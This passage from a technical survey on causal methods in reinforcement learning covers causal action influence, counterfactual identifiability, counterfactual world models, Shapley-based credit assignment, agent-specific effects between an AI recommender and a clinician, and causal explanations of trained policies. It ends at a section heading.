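C(a | s) = E[ln (P(a | s, s′) / π(a | s))]

In the cup example, when the arm is gripping the cup, the action can be inferred from the cup's movement. The inverse model then gives the action that occurred a probability of 1, compared with 0.5 under the policy, so the score is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2. When the arm is far from the cup, the cup's movement provides no information about the action, so both probabilities are 0.5 and the score is ln 1 = 0. The inverse model only has to choose from a list of actions, which is much easier than predicting an image. A second network learns the average scores, so the agent can look them up before acting.

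Liu and colleagues state that an action is a cause of the next state exactly when its score is positive. This holds for the actions taken together, since all their scores are zero only if the choice makes no difference, but a single action can score zero and still affect the next state. Suppose an agent can move left, move right or let a coin decide, and chooses each option equally often. The coin option scores zero because its outcomes match the average, half left and half right, even though choosing it instead of "left" changes what happens.

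Actions that do nothing can also have positive scores. In one test environment, an agent on a grid has seven actions. In an open space, turning left, turning right and moving forward each lead to a different state, while the other four leave everything unchanged. If the policy is uniform, each turn or forward move scores ln 7 ≈ 1.95 and each idle action scores ln(7/4) ≈ 0.56. A threshold can separate the two groups here, but the right threshold depends on how many actions share an outcome.

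The full method therefore first groups actions that lead to similar next states. It divides each action's score by the total for its group and keeps the action if its share exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 in the main experiments. On the grid, each movement is alone in its group and has a share of 1, while each idle action has a share of 0.25, so the rule keeps only the three movements. But two useful actions with identical effects would each have a share of 0.5, so the rule would remove both.

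The grid experiments compared the full method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that uses every action, and with versions that used only the scores or only the groups. The groups-only version picked a random action from each group. The table gives the average reward, which cannot exceed 1:

| Task | PPO | Scores only | Groups only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and fetch a box | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
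| Four rooms, find the green ball | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Four rooms, find the grey key | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Four rooms, find the red ball | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Nine rooms, find the blue key | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In three other tasks, all these methods scored within 0.05 of one another. Grouping therefore explains nearly all of the improvement in final reward, and the causal scores add at most 0.01. The causal scores may still help an agent learn faster, since Liu and colleagues report that the full method improved fastest in some of the harder tasks.

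They also tested the methods on four Atari games with all 18 joystick actions available. The full method scored 6,952 in Time Pilot and 915 in Space Invaders, compared with 4,987 and 705 for PPO. A grouping method that always took the default action from each group scored 6,473 and 864. These tests did not include the version that picks a random action from each group, so they don't show how much the causal scores contributed.

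### Hidden causes

A dependence between the action and the next state is a causal effect only if the state includes every common cause of the two. Suppose a turntable carries a cup left or right at random, and an operator who can see which way it will turn moves a distant robot arm the same way. If the records omit the turntable, the estimated influence is 0.69, even though the arm has no effect on the cup. Drawing actions uniformly when computing the estimate does not correct this, because the network was trained on the confounded records.

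Seitzer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent observes the full state. In their task with a rotating table, for example, the recorded state includes the table's angle, its speed and how far it is about to turn. An agent that learns from its own actions can also avoid the problem when it observes only part of the state, as long as the model receives everything that the policy used.

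Armengol Urpí and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects both the agent's action and the environment's next state, and their method cannot detect one that does. This assumption is less secure for the kitchen demonstrations, because people controlled the arm remotely. The records contain the positions of the joints and objects but not their speeds. If a door was already swinging, its motion could have affected both the operator's next movement and the door's next position.

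Hidden causes can also conceal an effect. If an unrecorded fault reverses the arm's controls on a random half of the steps, the influence is zero, even though the other action would have sent the cup the opposite way on every step.

### Errors in the transition model

An inaccurate model can show influence where none exists. Suppose the arm is far from the cup, but the network predicts positions 0.1 mm apart for the two actions. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 mm, the estimated influence is only about 0.001. If the standard deviation is 0.01 mm, the two predictions hardly overlap and the estimate is almost 0.69. A tiny error can therefore look like full control if the predicted standard deviation is too small. An exploration bonus makes this worse, because it rewards the agent for visiting states where the model overestimates its influence.

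Visiting those states produces data that can correct the model, and Seitzer and colleagues retrain it as the agent learns. They also cap the bonus to limit the effect of extreme values. The model also underestimated influence in one episode, where its estimate stayed low even though the arm was hovering close enough to touch the object. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their networks sometimes had difficulty learning how actions affect objects.

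An agent with a fixed dataset cannot correct its model by exploring. The kitchen demonstrations contain few random actions, so estimating influence from uniformly drawn actions would have required the model to extrapolate. Armengol Urpí and colleagues addressed this by adding data from random actions in the simulator to the model's training data, so the kitchen results did not come from the original demonstrations alone.

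Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reduce model error in *CAIMAN* by building in some physics. They trained a four-legged robot to push boxes, using causal action influence as an exploration bonus. A simple formula predicts that the box moves if the robot is close and heading towards it, and a network learns to correct the formula for friction, collisions and other effects. They also draw actions only from velocities close to the robot's current one, since a command the legs cannot carry out in time gives no real control.

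In simulated tasks with walls, the robot learned to push the box to its target with this combined model, but failed with either the formula or a fully learned model alone. A real robot using the trained policy also pushed a 5.5 kg box without further training. These results suggest that model accuracy matters a great deal in practice, though success at pushing does not directly measure how accurate the influence estimates are.

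### Delayed effects

Causal action influence measures only an action's effect on the next state. Suppose a button opens a door two steps after a robot presses it. Pressing the button affects the button's next state but not the door's, so the robot's one-step influence on the door is zero. A bonus for influencing the door would not encourage the robot to press the button. Seitzer and colleagues leave such effects to future work and suggest estimating the influence of objects on one another as a first step.

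*CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach by comparing longer predictions. It uses a video model to predict several future steps with and without a proposed robot action. A second model rates how well each future serves the task, and the action's "causal action gain" is the rating with the action minus the rating without it. For example, an action that moves the robot away from a nearby object may still get a good rating because the robot remains fairly close, but its gain is negative.

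Both predictions start from the same observation, so the gain does not mix the action's effect with differences in the starting situation. Guo and colleagues present this as adjusting for the observation as a confounder, but it does not adjust for anything the observation omits. Unlike causal action influence, the gain requires predicting what happens without the action, which the model may have had little data to learn.

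Subtracting the same baseline from every proposed action keeps their ranking but changes which actions training encourages, because training discourages an action with a negative gain even if it is the best of those proposed. The complete system succeeded in 74.2% of trials on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 71.5% for the best of the other systems listed. On LIBERO, another set of robot tasks, the figures were 99.8% and 98.5%. These comparisons test the whole system, so they do not show whether the estimated gains match the real effects of the actions.

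*MAGIC* (2026) studies delayed effects on other agents and proves that a multi-step score can detect effects that a one-step score misses. It also bounds the score's error in terms of the errors in the model's simulated futures. Those errors can build up over a long simulation.

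## Estimating what would have happened under another action

An agent may win a game because it made a good move or because it was lucky. The move's average effect is not enough to tell which, so one has to estimate what would have happened in the same game with a different move and the same luck. Such estimates can help an agent learn from fewer attempts, because they separate the effects of its actions from luck. But a counterfactual about a single run usually depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with records or experiments.

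### Infer the noise, change the action, recompute

As in the store example, one computes a counterfactual by inferring the noise from what happened, changing the action and recomputing what follows with the same noise. Judea Pearl calls these three steps abduction, action and prediction.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps with a simple game. The agent sees a number c and picks a number a. Random noise u, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then shifts the pick to a + u. The reward is σ² − (c − a − u)², so the best policy is to pick a = c, which earns zero on average.

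Suppose σ is 10, the agent sees 3 and picks 5, and the pick lands on 9. The noise was therefore 4 and the reward was 100 − 36 = 64. If the agent had picked 3, the same noise would have moved the pick to 7, for a reward of 100 − 16 = 84, which is 20 points more than it received.

Picking 5 lowers the reward by only 4 points on average. An agent that tried each number once, with separate noise, would struggle to notice this, because the difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of about 204. If both picks have the same noise, the standard deviation falls to 40, and the agent needs only 1/26 as many pairs for an equally precise estimate. This is why counterfactuals help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward.

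Here the outcome reveals the noise exactly. When it does not, we repeat the last two steps for many noise values that fit the evidence.

### Why experiments leave counterfactuals open

A model can predict the effect of every intervention correctly and still give the wrong counterfactual, as the example of the two drugs showed. Let U be the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let an agent choose an action A, also 0 or 1. In the mismatch model, the outcome Y is 1 exactly when A and U differ. In the luck model, Y equals U whichever action the agent chooses.

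| Coin | Mismatch model, A = 0 | Mismatch model, A = 1 | Luck model, A = 0 | Luck model, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column has one 0 and one 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(A)) is 0.5 for both actions in both models. Suppose the agent chose A = 0 and the outcome was Y = 1. In both models, the coin must have landed 1. Choosing A = 1 instead would have changed Y to 0 in the mismatch model but left it at 1 in the luck model.

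No experiment on A can distinguish the models, because each run shows the outcome of only one action. A causal graph cannot distinguish them either, because both are consistent with a graph in which A may affect Y and no hidden cause affects both. Another model could apply the mismatch rule in a random share of runs and the luck rule in the rest, so the probability that Y would still have been 1 under the other action could be anything from 0 to 1. Recording the coin would distinguish the models.

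The range is narrower when the outcome is nearly certain. If Y were 1 in 90% of runs under each action, then at least 80% of runs would give Y = 1 under both. Among runs with A = 0 and Y = 1, the probability that Y would also have been 1 under A = 1 would be at least 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89.

### Counterfactuals from neural causal models

The 2021 theorems on graph-constrained neural causal models (NCMs) covered observations and interventions. In *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022) extend them to counterfactuals. They prove that for every SCM with a given graph, some NCM with the same graph matches it at all three layers. They also prove that a counterfactual is identifiable among these NCMs exactly when it is identifiable among all SCMs with that graph. As before, the proofs assume that the variables have finitely many values and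 that the graph has no cycles.

The three conditions under which an NCM gives true intervention effects therefore also apply to counterfactuals, and the data can include experiments as well as observations. The counterfactual in the coin example is not identifiable, so two NCMs could fit all the data perfectly while one gives the answer 0 and the other gives 1.

A graph does rule out some counterfactuals, as Xia and colleagues show with a casino example. Each day the casino gives its three slot machines winning chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A data scientist suspects that the casino predicts which machine a customer will choose and gives that machine the chance of 0.4. In her model, a customer wins with probability 0.4 on any machine, whether the customer chose it or was assigned to it. But a customer who chose machine 2 would have won with probability 0.6 on machine 0. If the true graph has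 only an arrow from the choice to the outcome, this difference is impossible, because the choice then carries no information about the chances on the other machines. Her model agrees with that graph on all interventions but not on counterfactuals. An NCM with that graph could not produce her counterfactual, since its networks for the choice and the outcome share no noise.

This kind of restriction makes some counterfactuals about groups identifiable. For example, if nothing hidden affects both treatment and recovery, experiments can show how patients who received one treatment would have fared on average with another, though not what would have happened to each patient.

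To test whether a counterfactual is identifiable, Xia and colleagues again train two NCMs on the same data, one to make the answer as high as possible and the other to make it as low as possible. This is harder than for interventions because the models may have to fit several datasets at once. The researchers therefore train a discriminator network to tell real data from an NCM's samples, and train the NCM to produce samples the discriminator can't distinguish from real data. A counterfactual question may also involve two versions of the same variable, which they compute using the same noise draws.

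They tested this on four questions and four graphs, with and without experimental data, for a total of 32 settings. A version trained by maximum likelihood did slightly better than the discriminator version when the answer was identifiable but much worse when it was not, perhaps because it tended to call everything identifiable. This is more dangerous than the opposite mistake because the user then trusts an estimate the data do not support. When one variable had 16 dimensions instead of one, the likelihood version failed because it must compute a probability for every possible value, while the discriminator version still performed decently. For identifiable questions, the discriminator version's average error consistently fell below 0.05 with enough data.

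### When an outcome reveals its noise

If the data and graph do not determine a counterfactual, an assumption about the functions may. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study models in which noise and outcome correspond one to one once the causes are fixed. If V = f(X, U), one can then recover the noise by inverting f and compute the counterfactual directly:

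u = f⁻¹(x, v)

v′ = f(x′, u)

Models that add noise to a function of the causes, V = g(X) + U, belong to this class.

A one-to-one correspondence is not enough by itself. Both coin models have it, since the action and outcome always reveal the coin. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that the counterfactual is identifiable under any of three sets of further conditions:

- **No hidden confounder.** The noise is independent of the causes, and the outcome always rises with the noise, or always falls with it, whatever the causes.
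- **An instrument.** A recorded variable affects the outcome only through X and is independent of the noise. It must have at least as many values as X and a strong influence on X. The function must again be monotonic, as well as smooth, and every value of X must be possible at every level of noise.
- **A recorded background variable.** X and the noise are independent once this variable is known, and it has a strong enough influence on the noise. The function must be smooth but need not be monotonic, and the outcome can have several dimensions.

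Monotonicity means that a run keeps its rank when the action changes. This excludes the mismatch model, where a higher U raises Y under A = 0 and lowers it under A = 1. Suppose trips take 10 to 20 minutes on one route and 10 to 30 on another, with all times in each range equally likely. A trip of 18 minutes on the first route was slower than 80% of trips there, so at the same rank it would have taken 26 minutes on the second.

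To learn such a model, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues generate noise that satisfies the required independence and train an invertible network to turn it into the observed outcomes. The network does not need to recover the true noise, because relabelling the noise values leaves every counterfactual unchanged. The researchers prove that if two one-to-one models agree on all counterfactuals, they can differ only by such a relabelling.

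In a visual test, the network received one point on an ellipse and had to draw the rest. The angle was the cause, and the unknown lengths of the two axes were the noise. The method's average error was 1%, while two networks trained without the causal structure did not produce ellipses.

A second test simulated video streaming. A player chooses a bitrate for each piece of video, and the bitrate affects how fast data arrive. The question is how fast they would have arrived at another bitrate. Monotonicity is plausible here because a link with more capacity delivers data faster at any bitrate. The table gives the squared error as a percentage of that of a standard simulator, which assumes that the bitrate has no effect on speed:

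| Training data | Condition used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bitrates chosen at random | No hidden confounder | 4.1% |
| Ten algorithms assigned at random | Instrument | 10.0% |
| Algorithms that use only the recorded buffer level | Background variable | 10.4% |
| Two such algorithms assigned at random | Both | 6.4% |

The third figure varied by ±7.8 points between runs. An earlier method designed for randomly assigned algorithms had an error of 9.3% but took over eight times as long to train as the instrument method.

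### Counterfactual world models

A world model is a transition model that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. Kim and colleagues propose a counterfactual world model, which also receives a transition that actually happened and predicts how it would have differed under another action. In a game where obstacles appear at random, an ordinary world model has to generate new obstacles, while a counterfactual one can copy the obstacles that appeared and change only the player's position.

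Kim and colleagues prove that a counterfactual model can be easier to learn than an ordinary model when the environment's randomness is complex compared with the effects of actions. An ordinary model has to learn how often each kind of noise occurs, while a counterfactual model can infer much of the noise from the recorded transition.

They use these models to improve REINFORCE, a standard method for training a policy. REINFORCE makes an action more likely if the return after it was higher than some baseline, and less likely if it was lower. Their version, REINFORCE Look Back, takes a real run and generates counterfactual versions of it from a given state s. Each version draws new actions from the policy but keeps the environment's noise. With m runs in total, the estimated gradient at that state is

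(1/m) Σ (G_j − b_j) ∇ log π(a_j | s)

where G_j is the return of run j, a_j is its action in s, and b_j is the average return of the other runs. An existing method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, uses the same formula with independent noise in each run.

The counterfactuals are not unique, yet Kim and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, with any SCM that reproduces the environment's transition probabilities. The proof has two parts:

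- Taken alone, each run is an ordinary one, because its noise has the usual distribution and its actions come from the policy. The terms with G_j therefore have the right average.
- The baseline b_j depends on the noise and on the other runs' actions, but not on a_j. Since ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's choices, subtracting the baseline does not change the average.

Neither part depends on how the outcomes of different actions are related within a run. These SCMs differ only in that relationship, so the choice between them affects only the variance of the estimate. Suppose the reward is Y in the coin example, the policy picks each action half the time, and m = 2. Both actions are equally good, so the true gradient is zero. With the luck model, both runs earn the same reward, so the estimate is always zero. With the mismatch model, the estimate is nonzero whenever the actions differ.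 It still averages to zero, but its variance is twice what it would be with independent noise.

Sharing noise helps when luck raises or lowers the return of all actions together, but can hurt when luck changes which action is best. With four runs, sharing noise is guaranteed to give lower variance than Leave-One-Out if the standard deviation of the shared luck is at least about 3.8 times that of the actions' effects.

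The proof assumes exact counterfactuals and noise that is independent from step to step. A learned model adds a bias that is at most proportional to the error in its predicted returns. A hidden variable that persists over time violates the independence assumption and can confound the effect of actions on outcomes.

If a simulator can replay the same noise with different actions, the model can learn from the resulting pairs. Otherwise, one can train an ordinary diffusion model, which generates the next image by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. Running it backwards on a real image recovers a pattern that would have produced that image, and running it forwards from that pattern with another action gives the counterfactual image.

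In the number-picking game, REINFORCE and Leave-One-Out got much worse as the noise increased, while Look Back with true counterfactuals learned faster and more steadily. In a multi-agent version, each agent's reward depended on everyone's choices, so the other agents acted as noise. True counterfactuals there required 1 + 3K plays per update for K agents with m = 4. For the same number of plays, CCA, a rival method that learns a baseline from hindsight, did better than Look Back with true counterfactuals. With learned counterfactual models, Look Back needed only one real play per update and outperformed CCA.

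The hardest test was Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles. Here the counterfactual model came from a diffusion model trained on ordinary play. Its obstacles differed from the real ones by 2.34 on a measure of pixel error, compared with 9.57 for the ordinary world model. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 15 training runs:

| Method | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
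|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7.57 ± 3.47 | 72.4 ± 18.6 |
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 9.53 ± 14.65 | 89.7 ± 31.7 |
| Leave-One-Out, true simulator | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Look Back, true simulator | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Leave-One-Out, world model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Look Back, counterfactual model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

Look Back had the fewest collisions with either data source. Leave-One-Out's results varied so widely that a single failed run out of 15 could explain most of the gap between the two methods. Look Back's main benefit may therefore be reliability, with little difference between the methods in a typical run.

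### Dividing credit among an agent's actions

Look Back compares whole returns, whereas *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the credit for a return among the individual actions in a run. It builds on a framework for causal explanations from *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025). The method replaces some of the actions with draws from a baseline policy, reruns the episode and records how much lower the return is. An action's credit is its Shapley value, which is the extra loss from replacing that action, averaged over all orders of replacing the actions one by one.

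In a simple example of theirs, the first action leads to a "skill" branch or a "luck" branch. On the skill branch, the last action earns 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides between 1 and 0. Suppose the agent chose skill and then acted correctly, and the baseline policy picks at random. The average losses are:

- 0.25 from replacing the first action alone, since half the time the agent ends up on the luck branch, which pays 0.5 on average;
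- 0.5 from replacing the last action alone;
- 0.5 from replacing both.

Replacing the first action reduces the reward by 0.25 if it is replaced first and by nothing if it is replaced second, so its credit is the average, 0.125. Replacing the last action reduces the reward by 0.5 if it is replaced first and by 0.25 if it is replaced second, so its credit is 0.375. The credits sum to 0.5, the difference between the actual reward and the average reward of random play.

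To set the noise in the rerun, Li and colleagues reuse the recorded outcome wherever the rerun has the same state and action as the original, and draw a new outcome everywhere else. This assumes an SCM in which each combination of state and action has its own independent noise. Any Markov decision process has such an SCM, but other SCMs also fit. In the coin example, after A = 0 and Y = 1, the method treats the outcome under A = 1 as a fresh coin flip. With a random baseline, the action then gets a credit of 0.25, compared with 0 in the luck model and 0.5 in the mismatch model.

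This ambiguity does not harm training, because Li and colleagues prove that the credits give the same average policy gradient as the original returns, so the best policy stays the same. It matters more if someone uses the credits to explain a single run in a random environment. The ambiguity does not arise in a deterministic environment, because there is no noise to redraw.

Computing exact Shapley values would require rerunning every possible subset of replacements. The researchers instead sample a few subsets and use each rerun to update the credits of all the actions. Their algorithm, φ-PPO, trains a policy with these credits as rewards and replays the stretches of experience with the largest credits more often.

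They compared φ-PPO with PPO, REINFORCE and eight other credit assignment methods. In a 100-step version of the skill-or-luck task, several of the other methods did as well or better when the rewards had no added noise. With noise of standard deviation 3 on every reward, φ-PPO outperformed them all, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. Each φ-PPO episode took twice as many simulator steps because of the rerun, but φ-PPO needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

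The second task required up to 25 correct choices in a row, with the full reward only at the end and a smaller one for stopping early. Every method started with one successful run in memory. All the other methods failed by 15 steps, and only φ-PPO with its replay method kept working beyond 10. But it used 16 reruns per episode, so it was more efficient in episodes but not in total simulator steps.

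The credit an action gets also depends on the baseline policy it is compared with. In a small maze, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline policy chose actions at random, nearly all 13 steps of the best route got similar credit, because one mistake could ruin the attempt. The steps after the door got almost no credit when the baseline policy was to walk straight to the goal and ignore walls, since that policy would have taken them anyway.

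### Effects that pass through other agents

With several agents, an action can change the outcome because the others respond to it. Suppose an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate these possibilities by comparing three versions of the same case:

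1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds naturally.
2. Everything happens as it did in reality.
3. The AI takes all its real actions, but the clinician takes the actions from the first version.

The difference in outcome between the third version and reality is the effect that passes through the clinician. Blocking arrows in the causal graph does not work as well. Blocking the AI's direct influence on the patient always gives an effect of zero through a clinician who responds only to the patient's condition, because the condition never changes. Leaving part of that influence in place can give a positive effect even when the clinician never overrides anything.

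All three versions share the same noise, so the answer needs an assumption like the one for one-to-one models. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that each variable's values have an order and that a higher noise value never moves the variable down that order. The assumption allows several noise values to give the same outcome, so it also suits variables with few values. They prove that the effect is identifiable under this assumption if the noise variables are independent. Any multi-agent Markov decision process has an SCM that satisfies the assumption, so observations cannot refute it.

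The order can matter a lot. In a test with six agents moving through a graph, the correct order for their actions was "up, down, straight", which is not obvious from the names. Most wrong orders caused large errors. Reversing the correct order did little harm, as the theory predicts, because the reversed order still pairs the same outcomes.

For failed treatments in the sepsis simulator, the researchers selected alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. The AI's own treatment choice would have seemed to be to blame if the researchers had looked only at the total effect.

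A follow-up by the same group divides the whole effect among agents and states. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define a mixed case in which the original action stays the same but all agents later act as they would have after the alternative. Then

Y(alternative) − Y(real) = [Y(mixed) − Y(real)] − [Y(mixed) − Y(alternative)]

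The first bracket is the effect through the agents' later actions. The second bracket, with its sign reversed, is the effect through the state. The equation always holds because Y(mixed) cancels. Two effects that both start from the real case would not always add up to the total, just as direct and indirect effects did not add up for a network that multiplies its inputs.

In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the recommendation and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this probability, 0.374 came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the change in the patient's condition.

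Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the agents' part among the agents. In their tests, the sum of the agents' separately measured effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, so measuring each agent separately is not enough. They divide the part due to the patient's condition among the later states, according to how much each state's noise reduces the uncertainty about that part. In this case, almost all of it went to the state at step 13.

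The researchers suggest using the results to assign blame. A clinician who has never worked with this AI may be unable to predict its responses, so one could leave out the AI's share and give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision. For real patients, such a precise figure would depend on an assumed order of outcomes that no trial could confirm. The researchers propose reporting bounds where this assumption is in doubt, although the shares would then not add up to the total effect.

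## Explaining a trained policy by intervening on its inputs and actions

An engineer may want to know why a trained policy chose a certain action, or why it does well in some episodes and badly in others. To explain a single action, one can change a feature of the state inside a causal model and see whether the action changes. To explain performance over whole episodes, one can disturb the policy's actions while it runs and see how the reward changes.

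### Letting a change spread to other features

A common way to explain an action is a saliency map, which shows how much the policy's output changes when one part of its input changes while the rest stays fixed. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this misses part of a feature's influence when features cause one another. For example, suppose a policy uses humidity, sunlight and crop weight to decide how much to irrigate a field. Humidity affects crop weight, so it can affect irrigation both directly and through crop weight.

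Their method needs a causal graph, which the analyst supplies. It contains three kinds of arrow:

- arrows between features at the same step, such as humidity to crop weight;
- arrows from every feature to the action;
- arrows from one step's features and action to the next step's features.

Each variable also has independent noise, so the graph excludes hidden confounders. The analyst uses recorded episodes to fit a function for each variable, including the action. The method assumes that the noise is added to the function's output, so the analyst can calculate the noise by subtracting that output from the recorded value.

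The program then computes a counterfactual with the same noise, changing feature i by a small amount δ and letting the change spread. If the recorded action was a and the recomputed action is a′, the feature's importance is

w_i = |a′ − a| / δ

The final score is the average for an increase and a decrease of the same size.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the score with a small model:

S₁ = U₁

S₂ = 2S₁ + U₂

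S₃ = −V + U₃

A = S₁ − 2S₂² + 3S₃ + U_A

The policy receives S₁, S₂ and S₃ but not V, which is in the records. In one case S₁ is 0.5 and U₂ is −0.14, so S₂ is 0.86. If S₁ rises by 0.1 and S₂ stays the same, the action rises by 0.1, which gives a score of 1. If S₂ instead follows its own equation, it rises to 1.06 and the action falls by 0.668, which gives a score of 6.68. Lowering S₁ by 0.1, with S₂ again following its equation, gives a score of 5.08, so the average for raising and lowering S₁ is 5.88.

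| Variable changed | Score if its effects spread | Score if the other inputs stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 5.88 | 1 |
| S₂ | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| S₃ | 3 | 3 |
| V | 3 | None, since V is not an input |

S₁ goes from the least important input to the most important. Its effect also changes direction, which the score does not show because it uses the absolute value.

Setting one input of a network while holding the others fixed is also an intervention, although Wang and colleagues call this version "associational". It gives the input's direct effect on the policy's output, while their score gives the total effect. An engineer checking for a faulty sensor would want the direct effect, because a wrong humidity reading does not change the crop. To predict what the policy would do in more humid weather, the engineer would want the total effect. Letting the change spread to other features also avoids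 some of the unfamiliar inputs that arise when only one feature changes.

### A car that has to stop in time

In one test case, a car must reach an endpoint as fast as possible and stop there. The state is the car's speed, its distance X from the start and its distance D to the end. The policy accelerates fully until D falls to a critical value, then brakes fully, so D alone determines the action. In the causal graph, X causes D, because D is the track length minus X.

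The importance of both X and D peaked at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, around when the car starts to brake. The previous step's X had the same peak one step later. Speed, the previous action and the previous step's D all scored zero throughout. A saliency map would give X zero at every step, because the policy does not use X once it has D.

The figure of 0.502 means little by itself. The action has only two values, so a small change in X either flips it or leaves it unchanged, and the score is the result divided by δ. A larger δ gives a lower peak that lasts for more steps. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores computed with different values of δ.

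The score for X also depends on the direction of the arrow between X and D, which the data do not establish. X and D always add up to the length of the track, so a graph in which D causes X would fit the data equally well. With that graph, changing X would not change D, and X would score zero. Wang and colleagues justify drawing the arrow from X to D on physical grounds, since the distance the car has travelled determines how far it still has to go. This is sensible as long as the endpoint is fixed.

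### Earlier steps and actions that do not change

To score a feature from an earlier step, the method joins several copies of the one-step graph, each with the same functions. A change to that feature then passes through the later states and actions to the current action.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with Blackjack, where the player either draws another card or stops. Adding one point to the player's hand rarely changes the best choice, so the hand scored zero at most steps even though it obviously matters. They therefore define a second score, which measures the change in the action's Q-value instead of the change in the action itself. By this score, more recent actions mattered more, while the player's hand and the dealer's card mattered about equally at every earlier step.

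The Q-value score can be high for a feature that the policy does not use. Suppose the reward is 100S₂ + aS₁ and the action a can be anything from −1 to 1. The best policy picks 1 or −1 according to the sign of S₁ and does not use S₂. But S₂ gets a score of 100 and S₁ a score of at most 1. Wang and colleagues recommend the action score by default, with the Q-value score as a supplement.

The causal graph adds more when the features affect one another more strongly. In a simulated moon landing, the scores were similar to those of a saliency map except for the lander's position and angle, which also affect whether its legs touch the ground.

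### Disturbing the actions of a running policy

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) explains the total reward of an episode instead of a single action. The method adds a small random number to each action the policy chooses, then carries out the result. This is a shift intervention, which adds to the value a variable's function produces instead of replacing the function. The policy keeps running and can react to the consequences of each disturbance.

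An episode can contain thousands of state and action values, so a causal model of all of them would explain little to a person. Kekić and colleagues therefore learn a model with only two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y:

Y = αZ + constant + noise

Like other models over coarser variables, this one has to be linked to the detailed system, which requires learning two functions. The function τ computes Z from all the states and actions in an episode, and the function ω converts the disturbances into a shift of Z.

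The learned model should be interventionally consistent, which means that two procedures give the same distribution of Z and Y for every disturbance i:

1. Apply i to the full system, run it, and compute Z and Y from the resulting episodes.
2. Shift Z by ω(i) in the small model and compute Y from Z.

For example, suppose a policy chooses two actions independently, both normally distributed, and the reward is Y = 2A₁ − A₂ plus normal noise. Then Z = 2A₁ − A₂ is consistent, with ω(i) = 2i₁ − i₂. Adding 0.1 to the first action raises the average reward by 0.2 in both procedures. Z = A₁ is not consistent, because disturbing A₂ changes the reward without changing Z, and in the small model disturbances can affect the reward only through Z.

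Perfect consistency is rarely possible, so training treats both distributions as normal and minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. With a flexible τ, the distribution of Z can have several peaks and be hard to interpret, so a penalty keeps it close to normal. In simulations, the penalty helped most when the disturbances were weak compared with the system's own noise.

Kekić and colleagues make τ readable by building it from bell-shaped functions, each of one variable at one time step. Z is a weighted sum of these functions, so a heat map can show which values of a variable raise or lower Z at each step. However, τ then cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of values, such as a torque that helps only when a pendulum is at a certain angle.

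### When only one explanation fits

If many different choices of Z were equally consistent, any one of them would be a poor explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that τ is unique, apart from its scale and an added constant, under these assumptions:

- Each state and action equals a function of other states and actions plus noise, and this noise is independent of the noise in the rewards.
- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, as is true of normal noise.
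- Z affects Y, so α is not zero.
- The small model is exactly consistent for shifts of every size in every state and action.

The proof compares two functions τ that both meet these conditions. Both match the average reward under every shift, so their difference averages to zero under every shift. Each shift moves the noise distribution to a new position, and the Fourier condition ensures that a difference that averages to zero at all positions is itself zero, so the two functions are the same.

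The theorem does not guarantee that a consistent model exists. Kekić and colleagues constructed a family of systems that have one and tested the method on ten random members. The method recovered the known τ and ω with almost no error from ten million different disturbances per system.

The theorem does not cover the experiments with trained policies, which disturbed only the actions, mostly by small amounts, and where the fit was approximate. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the disturbances leave part of the possible range untried, infinitely many choices of τ can minimize the consistency measure used in training. The explanations below may therefore not be the only ones that fit.

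### A pendulum and a table-tennis robot

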